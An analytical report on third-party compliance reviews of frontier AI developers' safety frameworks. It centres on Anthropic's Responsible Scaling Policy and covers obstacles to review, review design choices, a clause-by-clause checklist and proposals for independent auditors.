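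At least one review should probably have taken place by now. If the promise dates from October 2024, the first review was due around October 2025 and the second around October 2026. If it dates from May 2025, the first was due around May 2026. The word "approximately" allows for some delay. Anthropic could also argue that the February 2026 rewrite restarted the schedule, which would put the first review in early 2027. That argument is weak if the promise dates from October 2024, as it seems to, because the first review was then due before the rewrite.

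If Anthropic has not commissioned a review, it has probably missed one of its own procedural commitments. If it has commissioned one privately, it may have kept to the RSP, but it has not done what paragraph VIII calls for. Readers of the policy learn that a third party will check the company's adherence at some point, but not who will do it, when, or what the reviewer will be allowed to see.

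## Why most outside involvement has been model testing

Most of the leading developers have let outsiders test their models, but apparently only Anthropic and G42 have promised an outside check on whether they comply with their safety frameworks. No developer seems to have publicly explained this difference, so any explanation is partly guesswork. There is good evidence that compliance review faces several obstacles, but it is much harder to show that they influenced any developer's decision.

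### Vague promises

A reviewer needs specific commitments to compare a company's conduct with, and safety frameworks often don't contain them. One framework quoted by Stelling and colleagues says the company "may engage relevant and appropriate external actors", and only "where appropriate". Such a promise would be hard to break. Homewood and colleagues point to a similar clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks differ in when they involve outsiders and how much those outsiders do.

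Even thresholds that look precise can be hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. If it hadn't, a compliance reviewer would have struggled to say whether it had broken its policy.

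Plenty of direct evidence shows that the frameworks are vague, but they also contain promises that a reviewer could check today. These examples all come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP.

| Promise | Could a reviewer check it now? |
|---|---|
| Outside parties evaluate models "as appropriate" | No, because Anthropic decides what is appropriate |
| Anthropic will "usually" seek feedback on draft Risk Reports from trusted outsiders | Barely, because "usually" allows exceptions |
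| Anthropic "regularly" reviews how it implements the policy | Only whether any such reviews took place |
| A Risk Report comes out every three to six months | Yes, from public dates |
| The date a Risk Report covers is at most 30 days before publication | Yes, from public dates |
| At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report | Yes, from distribution records |
| The board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible violations | Yes, from board papers |

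Some commitments in safety frameworks are specific enough to check. Anthropic could tell in 2024 that its evaluations were three days late because its policy set an interval for them. Vague wording elsewhere could make a review incomplete, but it doesn't explain why nobody has published one.

A better version of the argument is that the promises that matter most for safety are vague, and those that include numbers mostly concern paperwork. This is roughly true of the RSP, and partly deliberate. Anthropic's first policy specified details such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. The company dropped such details in October 2024 because it found that specific methods can go out of date. Since February 2026 it has put some of its most ambitious plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". A reviewer could report that Anthropic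 missed one of these goals, but could hardly call that a breach.

Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, a company that says it "may" consult experts would instead state when it must. They also suggest that companies name who is responsible for new security measures and which sources they will rely on when choosing those measures. Reviewers could help by listing the commitments that were too vague to assess. Because a review is one of the easier ways to get a clearer framework, a company loses that help while it waits for a clearer framework before commissioning a review.

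### Confidential records

An outsider can test a model over the internet, but a compliance reviewer needs the company's records. Homewood and colleagues warn that these records may reveal suppliers, security systems and internal procedures, which would help someone plan a break-in. If the reviewer stores the records carelessly, attackers also gain a second target. The researchers are most concerned about the theft of model weights and of staff's practical knowledge of how to develop models, since either theft could affect national security.

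The paper's evidence comes from other industries. One study it cites counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020, or about twelve a year. But the paper doesn't say how many involved reviewers, or how many third parties had similar access without any trouble, so the figure is little help in judging how risky a review is. The paper also reports that an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later exploited it to reach data stored by the bank Capital One. If this account is right, it closely matches what a developer might fear. But it is a single case, and the paper describes such abuse as unlikely.

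METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it has seen confidential material from several developers, so attackers have a reason to try again.

Homewood and colleagues propose remedies used in other highly sensitive industries. A company can log every file a reviewer opens, divide the work so that no reviewer sees everything, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. It can also vet reviewers much as it vets new staff.

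The legal risk is harder to manage with access controls and logging. Under the RSP, Anthropic may withhold material even from the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports if sharing it would endanger its legal right to keep the material confidential, though it expects this to be uncommon. A compliance reviewer might face this problem more often, because staff worried about a possible breach are likely to consult the company's lawyers about it.

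#### What companies already share

Companies already let outsiders see sensitive material. Anthropic has outside certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard, and private firms routinely review security compliance at banks and cloud providers. Reviewers of risk assessments have had similar access since METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used material from an earlier review, including five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

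Access widened again in October 2026, when METR's team started working inside Anthropic. The team's access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and communications protected by attorney-client privilege.

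Anthropic even gives confidentiality as a reason for involving outsiders. It can't tell the public everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows evaluators the evidence and has them publish their conclusions. The same reasoning applies to board papers and approval records, which would usually be less useful to a thief or a competitor than the training data and forecasts METR has seen, though more useful to someone suing the company. Security concerns may well have discouraged compliance reviews before 2025, but they are a weak explanation for the lack of reviews since then, at least at Anthropic.

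### A shortage of reviewers

In 2023 and 2024, most of the organisations that developers could turn to for outside involvement were testers. Governments set up institutes to evaluate models, and METR said its priority was to develop the science of evaluations. METR also said that nobody should consider its early work an audit of GPT-4 or Claude, because that work was informal, took place under confidentiality agreements and lacked the access a proper evaluation needed.

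One explanation is that few compliance reviewers from other industries knew much about advanced AI. Homewood and colleagues found that evaluation organisations lacked experience of compliance reviews, while the large accounting firms had that experience but knew little about the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are at an early stage. Anthropic's RSP also notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its Risk Reports.

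But that remark appears in a section of the RSP where Anthropic promises to seek such reviews anyway. By the time version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, METR had completed three reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR started as a testing organisation and learned to review risk arguments by doing it, and somebody could have learned to review compliance the same way.

An Anthropic employee once publicly doubted that any third party could carry out a strong audit at the time. Someone from METR replied that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for less laborious work such as going through a checklist of good evaluation practice or having a METR employee observe a company's processes. METR had an interest in getting more access, but Anthropic also had an interest in blaming a shortage of capable auditors. METR's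 later work suggests that it was largely right about access, since its reviews became much more detailed once Anthropic shared more.

The shortage may now be easing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess alignment. This is close to a mandate for compliance review, and Amodei committed Anthropic to the proposal whether or not other companies followed. In October Anthropic named METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

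SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the role, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The criticism about authority is fair, but it applies equally to embedded testers and embedded reviewers. METR's October and November publications about Anthropic covered risk and the pace of research, so Anthropic's promise to have its adherence to its safety framework verified has not yet produced a public result.

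Companies can also still choose testing alone. Anthropic and others have signed a White House accord that Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". If that wording is accurate, a company could keep the pledge by working only with evaluators.

### Bad publicity and liability

A developer can use the results of almost any competent test. If outsiders find a way past a filter, staff can fix the filter, and a high score on a difficult task may impress customers. A finding that the company broke its own policy is also useful to management, but journalists and lawyers can more easily use it against the company. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review might show that a company knew about a possible harm and didn't respond properly, which could help to establish negligence in court. They add that several kinds of US law, including export controls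 and consumer protection law, may already apply to developers. A reviewer might also wrongly find a breach, which would bring the company bad press it didn't deserve.

All this gives developers a motive to avoid compliance reviews, but it is only an inference that they acted on it. Some of their behaviour suggests otherwise. Anthropic published its own list of lapses in 2024, disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers in 2026, and let METR publish an unfavourable review of its reasoning. In the first two cases, though, Anthropic decided how to describe what had gone wrong. In the third, METR criticised a weak argument, which is probably less of a legal problem than a broken promise.

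Fear of publicity explains the lack of published results better than it explains the lack of reviews, because a company can commission a review and keep the findings to itself. If a law firm does the work, attorney-client privilege may protect the findings from disclosure in many jurisdictions.

Reviews can also benefit companies. Homewood and colleagues expect that staff who anticipate a review will follow the framework more closely, that boards will learn about problems they would otherwise miss, and that customers and competitors will have more reason to trust the company. Trust between competitors matters because some developers' promises depend on what others do. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to match or exceed the overall risk reduction of competitors with highly capable models, delaying its own work if necessary. This promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all of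 those competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Compliance reviews at those companies could provide part of that evidence.

But much of this benefit goes to competitors and the public, while the company under review bears any embarrassment, so each developer would probably prefer the others to go first. Incentives are therefore one of the more convincing explanations, even though no developer is on record admitting to them.

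### Cost and reluctant staff

Compliance reviews take up a lot of staff time. Managers negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews, and lawyers supervise what the reviewer sees. Fees rise with the length of the work, which takes longer if records are scattered across many teams. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving lawyers early, and starting with a meeting to set expectations. A company can also review itself beforehand and fix any problems it finds, or choose a narrower review.

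These costs are real, but they can't have been decisive for the largest developers. METR's investigation of automated research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 took a little over half a year of one person's work, and Anthropic accepted that for a single risk. A yearly review limited to procedure would probably need no more. Cost is a better explanation for small developers, since some of the expense is fixed however narrow the review. Testing may also look cheaper to developers because others often pay for it. A government funds AISI, and METR takes no payment for its assessments.

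A compliance reviewer also depends on employees being willing to talk, but they may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Money can make this worse. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value might have a similar effect. Testers can avoid much of this problem because a model's score on a hacking task doesn't depend on whether the developer's staff are candid.

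The proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements allow. Anthropic has some of these. Its staff can report possible violations of the RSP anonymously. In March 2026 it published an updated reporting policy that also lets them make informal inquiries. Сизов reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

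Homewood and colleagues also propose financial bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance. This could easily backfire, because employees whose pay depends on a clean review have an incentive to hide lapses from the reviewer. A bonus for reporting lapses would be safer.

The evidence on employees' reluctance to talk to reviewers comes mostly from other workplaces, and it is about the quality of a review, not whether a company would commission one. It seems unlikely that a developer decided against a review because its employees would say too little. Employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, and a developer might worry more about that.

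### Whether testing matters more

Perhaps outsiders have concentrated on models because the danger comes from them. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer because its developer filed every report on time. A company can also follow a weak framework perfectly, and a favourable compliance review might then reassure people who ought to be worried. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has too little information, or who wants to keep a large client, may wrongly declare a company compliant. They recommend giving reviewers adequate information, or at least acknowledging where it may be insufficient. They also suggest hiring several reviewers if one lacks the expertise, and avoiding any who sell the company other services.

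There is also a strong case for having the few people who understand these models test them. METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly partly because it was short of capacity, and an expert who spends a month reading board papers has a month less to study models. Anthropic said its thresholds were ambiguous because the science of evaluation wasn't yet developed enough to give clear answers. Better tests might fix that, but a compliance review wouldn't. Reviewing compliance is also a poor use of scarce experts when the framework changes every couple of months, as the RSP did in the first half of 2026.

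This is a strong argument for having put testing first. There is direct evidence that it motivated some of the testers, since METR said that evaluation science was its priority. It is much less clear whether developers reasoned the same way. A company that commissions tests because they matter most would presumably want them early enough to affect its decisions, yet OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after most of the company's staff could use the model.

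The argument is weaker as a reason to leave compliance unchecked. A test improves safety only if the developer acts on the result, and the framework sets out how the developer has said it will act. Better tests of Anthropic's models would not have revealed that the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms for eleven months. Testing models and checking compliance also do not always need the same people. An accountant who knows no biology can check who approved a release and when, although someone with technical knowledge would have to check the classifiers.

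The case for compliance review also gets stronger as models become more capable. When models could do little damage, the public mostly needed tests that showed this. Once tests have shown that a model is dangerous, further tests of the same ability add less, and safety depends more on whether the developer is running the protections it promised. OpenAI has already released two models that it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity.

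## How a compliance review of one developer would work

Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on reviewing a developer's compliance with its safety framework, so they wrote their own. Their paper covers voluntary reviews that a company commissions for itself. It breaks the planning into six choices and suggests three levels of ambition for each.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
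|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | The same, plus an evaluation organisation | The same, plus specialists in several fields |
| Information | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal reports, procedures and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations and technical systems |
| Method of assessment | The framework as written | A short list of specific requirements | A detailed list of specific requirements |
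| Disclosure | Say publicly that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share detailed results privately |
| Response to non-compliance | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

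A company can be ambitious about one choice and modest about another, but some combinations make little sense. Paying AI specialists is a waste if the reviewer sees only organisation charts and board minutes, which an accountant can read without their help. A detailed list of requirements is also of little use if the reviewer can't see the records needed to check them. The researchers think leading companies could manage either of the first two levels in their first review.

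### Choosing a reviewer

The paper rates six kinds of firm on five criteria.

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Evaluation organisations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consultancies | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
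| Security auditors | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together audited every company in the S&P 500 in 2017. They also check compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, and work for banks and defence clients. They are weaker on AI, and might decide that the market for these reviews is too small to be worth the risk to their reputation.

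Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have the strengths the accountants lack, and they have already agreed confidentiality arrangements with developers. But they are small, and they were new to compliance reviews when the paper came out.

Law firms know how to run an internal investigation and interview staff. Security auditors such as NCC Group can test whether a technical control works but have less experience assessing how a company makes decisions. AI audit firms such as BABL AI are good at turning a vague policy into concrete steps, but their clients mostly use AI models rather than build them, so these firms have rarely needed the security that a leading developer would expect. Consultancies have much the same strengths as the Big Four but don't usually sell compliance reviews.

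No type of firm rates high on all five criteria. Only the Big Four rate high on compliance reviews, and only evaluation organisations rate high on AI expertise. They are the only pair that rates high on all five when the better of their two ratings is used for each criterion, which is the main argument for combining them.

The argument for a partnership is stronger on expertise than on secrecy, because each partner can supply skills the other lacks, but a second organisation is another place from which material can leak. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgements, and the paper lists METR, which could get work from such a partnership, among its affiliations. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute, because a review requires both tracing an approval through a company's records and checking whether a classifier was really running, and few people can do both.

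A company could sign a separate contract with each firm, hire a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts the others. Accounting firms already subcontract outside specialists. A single lead firm makes it clearer who is responsible for the verdict. With separate contracts, each firm may assume that another has checked something. Anthropic named METR and the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators in October 2026. The paper rates METR's group high on AI expertise and Accenture's group low, and it rates both groups low for compliance reviews.

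### What the reviewer gets to see

Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers: structural information about how a company intends to govern itself, procedural information about the processes it has set up to do so, operational information about what staff do day to day, and technical information from the models and the systems around them.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to filter dangerous biology questions. An organisation chart (structural) names the manager responsible for the filter, and an internal procedure (procedural) requires engineers to switch it on before a release. An engineer might tell the reviewer in an interview (operational) that the team always does this except for internal tools. The system logs (technical) can show whether the filter was on at a particular time. A reviewer who stopped at the second tier would see a sensible procedure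 but not the exception, and might well conclude that the company complied.

The main reasons to stop a review at an early level are to save staff time and limit security risks. A few senior staff can provide structural documents without giving reviewers access to the company's systems. Procedural records can contain trade secrets and personal data, so someone has to redact them or supervise the reading. At the operational level, a reviewer may sit in on meetings, read message threads, or do a walkthrough, following one task from start to finish and noting who does each step. This reveals unwritten habits but takes up many teams' time. The technical level gives the firmest evidence but carries the greatest risk of theft.

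The middle level of ambition, which includes interviews but not logs, would be a reasonable choice for most procedural promises. It would probably not have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers, because people can't tell an interviewer about a mistake they haven't noticed. A company that chooses this level should avoid suggesting that the reviewer checked its safeguards. Under the paper's proposal, companies could also withhold sources they consider especially sensitive or expensive to provide, so it is important for the reviewer to list what was missing.

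### Turning promises into checks

The reviewer then needs a way to decide whether the developer did what the framework says. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, for example, commits the company to "promptly investigate" staff reports of possible violations, a sensible but imprecise commitment.

The simplest method is to assess the clause as written. The reviewer looks at how Anthropic handled past reports and gives a grade. The grade could be pass or fail, a degree of compliance, or the reviewer's confidence that the company complied. This method takes little work, and readers can compare each grade with the published text. But two reviewers could disagree about whether three weeks is prompt, and a company that fails learns little about what to change.

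The second method uses a control framework, which breaks a broader policy into specific requirements that a reviewer can check with a yes or no. For each promise in the policy, someone writes down the required outcome, called the objective, and then lists the controls, which are the rules, routines or technical measures that should achieve it. For the clause on investigations, Anthropic might decide that staff must log each report within two working days, assign an investigator within five, and record the findings and any corrective action.

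In the paper's mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. The five controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter, and meeting after each release.

The safety case could be wrong even with all five controls in place. Two people can monitor a document and miss its main error, and a quarterly meeting can go badly. Controls are evidence that the company has met the objective, and the quality of that evidence depends on who wrote them. In the paper's design, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls before the review, so a company that wants a favorable result can choose easy ones. One remedy would be to have the reviewer also judge whether the controls cover the promise, and to publish the list of controls.

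Reviewers usually test a random selection of controls for each objective. If they test two out of five and one of the five has failed, they have a 40% chance of finding the failure. This may be acceptable for routine paperwork, but it would be better to test every control on a safeguard against biological weapons.

The third method is to rate how mature the company's processes are, typically on a five-level scale. The paper applies such a scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting. At level 3, it produces forecasts consistently and uses them in management decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. Companies often aim for level 3, since few processes need to be perfect.

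A maturity rating is useful when a process exists but works badly, because it shows which part to improve. It also takes a lot of work to set up, and it can draw attention to processes when a single fix would be enough. Homewood and colleagues do not include it in any of their three levels of ambition. A compliance review needs only one threshold, between complying and not complying, while a maturity scale needs several.

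Control frameworks are the best of the three options for most parts of a safety framework, and finance and technology companies already use them widely. But they have to change whenever the safety framework does, which is a burden for a company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic has. Assessing the text as written is good enough for a clause that already contains a number or a date.

### What happens with the findings

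A company can say nothing about a review, say only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its plans for fixing what went wrong. Complete secrecy may make staff more candid, but it gives outsiders no more reason to believe that the company keeps its promises. Announcing only that a review took place is common elsewhere. For example, the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews of power plants confidential, but a plant may disclose that it has had one.

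Outsiders learn much more from a summary, provided the company can't leave out the bad parts. The paper suggests letting the reviewer write the summary, as often happens in finance. A detailed report gives the company the strongest incentive to comply, though readers may suspect that the redactions hide unfavourable findings. Companies can also give different versions to different readers. A government that had seen the detailed results could tell the public whether the summary was fair, much as bank supervisors do after examining a bank.

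#### Whether to delay a release

The company also has to decide what it will do if the reviewer finds that it hasn't complied. It could carry on as before, which keeps the first review from disrupting work but does little to encourage improvement. Or it could delay certain actions, such as training a model, releasing it or letting staff use it, until it has fixed the problem. The paper recommends defining these actions in advance, along with the key areas in which non-compliance would trigger a delay.

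None of the three levels of ambition requires a developer to comply in every area before work can continue. This seems right, because such a rule could delay a release over an evaluation that staff finished three days late, and employees would soon resent the reviews.

A more doubtful feature is that the company need only act on the findings it agrees with. Reviewers make mistakes, so the company needs some way to dispute a finding. But if the managers who want to release a model can also reject a finding that would delay it, the promise to delay does little to constrain them. Letting the board settle such disputes would be safer.

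#### How often to review

Companies could commission reviews whenever it suits them, at regular intervals, or when certain events occur. A company that chooses the timing can wait until it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to tidy up before the reviewer arrives. If the event is a planned release, tidying up beforehand is helpful, because that is when compliance matters most. But a review tied to a release may delay it, and problems can grow unnoticed when releases are far apart.

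The paper recommends a yearly review even at the comprehensive level, on the grounds that more frequent reviews probably wouldn't justify their cost. Even a yearly review of Anthropic would be complicated. According to the effective dates on its policy page, six versions of the RSP were in force at some point in the twelve months to the end of July 2026, so a reviewer covering that year would have needed six checklists. A short extra review after a major rewrite or a serious incident might be sensible.

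### A checklist for Anthropic's policy

The table below turns eight clauses from version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP into a checklist. The verdicts are based on public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Clause | Evidence needed | Can the public tell? | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Publication dates | Yes. Met: 24 February and 14 August 2026 | No new report by 14 February 2027 |
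| Choose a coverage date at most 30 days before publication | The two dates | Yes. Met: 15 July and 14 August 2026 | Publishing the same report on 15 August |
| Give updates on whether the company achieves its Roadmap goals | Dated goals and updates | Mostly. Met for the goals it has reported on | A target date passes without an update |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | The access list and the version those employees saw | No | 150 people on the list, or passages missing from their version |
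| Update the board every quarter on reports of possible violations | Board papers and the log of staff reports | No | A quarter without an update, or an update that leaves out unsubstantiated reports |
| Disclose every redaction in the public report | The public and private versions | Only in part | A passage removed without a mark |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | A dated record of the determination | **No clear verdict** | A determination in June and no analysis until August |
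| Complete an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted | Dated records of what the company concluded on both points | **No clear verdict** | A record that both conditions held, and no review |

#### The clauses that the public can check

Anthropic's update log introduces Risk Reports on 24 February, together with version 3.0 of the policy. The Next Web and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) both confirm that the second report came out on 14 August, 171 days later and ten days short of six months. Read literally, the clause also forbids Anthropic from publishing a report less than three months after the last one, but treating an early report as a serious breach would miss the clause's purpose.

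The second report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the rule allows. If Anthropic had published even a day later, it would have had to move the coverage date and check what had changed to comply. The rule doesn't apply to the February report because Anthropic added it only in version 3.4.

For the Roadmap, Anthropic publishes its goals with target dates, so anyone can check for updates. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and moved it to an archive on 19 October. This satisfies the promise to report on progress. However, Anthropic compared its system with the bounty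 results itself, so a reviewer could ask to see that comparison to check whether the goal was achieved.

The policy also says that Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't meet it. A reviewer could compare the old and new versions of a goal but would have to guess at the motive for the change unless someone had recorded it, so the reviewer could rarely reach a clear verdict on this part of the Roadmap section.

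#### The clauses that need company records

Anthropic used to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 changed this to at least 200 employees, partly because the company was growing and some material was too sensitive to circulate so widely. A reviewer would count the people who had access and compare their copy with the one that went to the board. Sharing a report probably doesn't require that anyone read it. If only a dozen people had opened the file, a good reviewer would mark the clause as met but still report the number, because the clause is meant to give many people inside the company the chance to object.

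To check the quarterly updates, the reviewer would compare the board papers, which show that an update took place, with the log of staff reports, which shows whether it was complete. A report that the recipient never logged would be missing from both, so the reviewer could also survey staff anonymously about how many reports they had made. It is unclear whether the board must get an update when nobody has reported anything. The safest practice is to send one that says so, because otherwise a reviewer can't distinguish a quarter with no reports from a forgotten update.

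Readers can see some of the redactions. In its February report, Anthropic kept the heading of an appendix it had removed. But only someone with both versions can tell whether it marked every omission. The August report is harder to judge because the private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up from AI, while the public version described it more vaguely. A reviewer would first check whether the public version marks the missing estimate as a redaction. If it doesn't, the reviewer has to decide whether replacing a number with a vaguer phrase counts as a redaction. It should, since the reader loses the same information either way, but the policy doesn't settle this.

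#### The clauses without a clear verdict

The 30-day clause applies only once Anthropic makes a determination. It was also part of the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview in spring. A newer example is Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic revealed in the August report and has no plans to release. SiliconANGLE describes it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

If Anthropic determined on or after 15 July that Model 2 posed significantly greater risks than the models it had already analysed, the report came out within 30 days. If Anthropic made that determination earlier, the report was late, unless the company had already published an analysis, and none has been found. Anthropic may also never have made the determination. Including Model 2 in the report doesn't prove that it did, because the policy allows Anthropic to cover additional models voluntarily. For the purposes of a Risk Report,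 the policy also counts any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing significantly greater risks, but the 30-day clause doesn't repeat this. A reviewer would want to know when staff started using Model 2, what they used it for, and who assessed it first.

The duty to complete an external review also depends on Anthropic's own conclusion, so it didn't apply to the August report even though METR thought the July models might have crossed the threshold. A reviewer could look for internal messages showing that the responsible staff had privately concluded that the models crossed it. If there are none, the reviewer can report that the company followed the rule as written, but not that the rule worked as intended.

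Even if the duty had applied, its 30-day provision would be nearly impossible for Anthropic to break, because the company only has to ask reviewers to comment within that time. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after it, but a late review isn't a breach by the company.

#### What each level of review would add

The public would learn little about these eight clauses from a minimalist review. The reviewer would see public documents and board minutes, so the only private clause it could check properly is the one on quarterly updates, and it couldn't tell whether those updates were complete. Management might give it a signed statement that 200 employees had received the report, which would be some evidence but would still come from the company under review.

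At the middle level, the reviewer could see access lists, approval emails and both versions of the report. That would be enough to judge every clause that allows a clear verdict, and it would probably help with the other two. So the reviewer could finish most of this checklist without access to any model or its weights, and without knowing much about AI. The middle level seems to suit the yearly review of procedure that Anthropic has promised.

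### What a clean result would mean

If a reviewer at the middle level marked all eight clauses as met, readers could be fairly confident that Anthropic published its reports on time and that its board and many of its employees had the information they needed to object. GovAI welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The review would improve on this by independently confirming some of the procedures behind them.

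A finding of compliance would not mean that the Risk Reports are right or that the safeguards work. Anthropic could publish a badly argued report on schedule, show it to 200 employees and mark every redaction, and none of the eight clauses requires anyone to check that a classifier is running. Two of the clauses depend on the company's own conclusions, so a reviewer should report them separately and leave them out of any total.

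A clean result should also reassure people more when the reviewer was more likely to find a problem if there was one. For example, a reader might think before the review that there is a 30% chance that a developer has broken an important promise. A reviewer who reads only board minutes might catch one such breach in five, and one who also examines logs and systems might catch four in five. If neither ever reports a breach that didn't happen, a clean result from the first should lower the reader's estimate to about 26%, and one from the second to about 8%. These detection rates are invented, but the difference between the two reviews is the main reason to ask what a reviewer saw before relying on the verdict.

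At the minimalist level, the company announces that a review took place and decides for itself whether to publish the result, so readers may never see it. Companies have an incentive to publish good results, so if a company announces a review but doesn't publish the result, it is reasonable to suspect that the review found problems.

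## Proposals for independent auditors of AI developers

A company that commissions its own compliance review chooses the reviewer, the scope and how much to publish, while its competitors may commission nothing. Some researchers would prefer a profession of auditors who examine every leading developer to a common standard, much as accountants examine listed companies. The most detailed plan is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, published with 47 co-authors in January 2026. Not all the co-authors endorse every claim, and some work for organisations that could be hired to do these audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

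### What the auditors would examine

The researchers want third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information" to do this. The plan covers developers whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best.

Audits would cover misuse, unintended AI behavior, and the theft or sabotage of models and data. They would also cover harms that arise from how people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Company policies only partly address these harms.

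The "relevant standards" include the company's own safety policies, regulations and industry best practice, so a single audit could address all four questions an outsider might ask, though some better than others.

| Question | What the auditors would do | How well they could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Run private tests and attack the safeguards | Fairly well, even in a short audit |
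| Is the developer's risk argument sound? | Check the written safety case against direct evidence | Fairly well in a longer audit |
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Compare practice with the company's stated policies | Fairly well in a longer audit, for the areas they sample |
| Is the framework good enough? | Compare it with regulation and best practice | Poorly, because nobody has agreed on detailed criteria |

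The researchers do not ask for a separate verdict on whether the developer followed its framework. Their outline of an audit report includes the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. In one of their sample conclusions, the auditor does confirm that the company followed its release gate, the checks a model must pass before launch, for one deployment. In another, the auditor only agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. An auditor could write the second kind of conclusion and mention a broken promise only in the reasoning, which the public might never see because the company may publish just a summary. Auditors will have gathered the evidence anyway, so adding a separate verdict on compliance would take almost no extra work.

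The lack of agreed criteria is a bigger problem. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems and their components, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals. Auditors can partly avoid the lack of agreed criteria when they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, because the company has already written the standard.

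### Why they would look at the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. The researchers call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the best-known product while partners or staff use a version with weaker controls. Someone may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out when a program chains together many smaller steps. The company may also secure its model weights poorly even though it protects its public service well.

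An auditor who looked only at Anthropic's public product, for example, would have missed the eleven-month gap in its biology classifiers.

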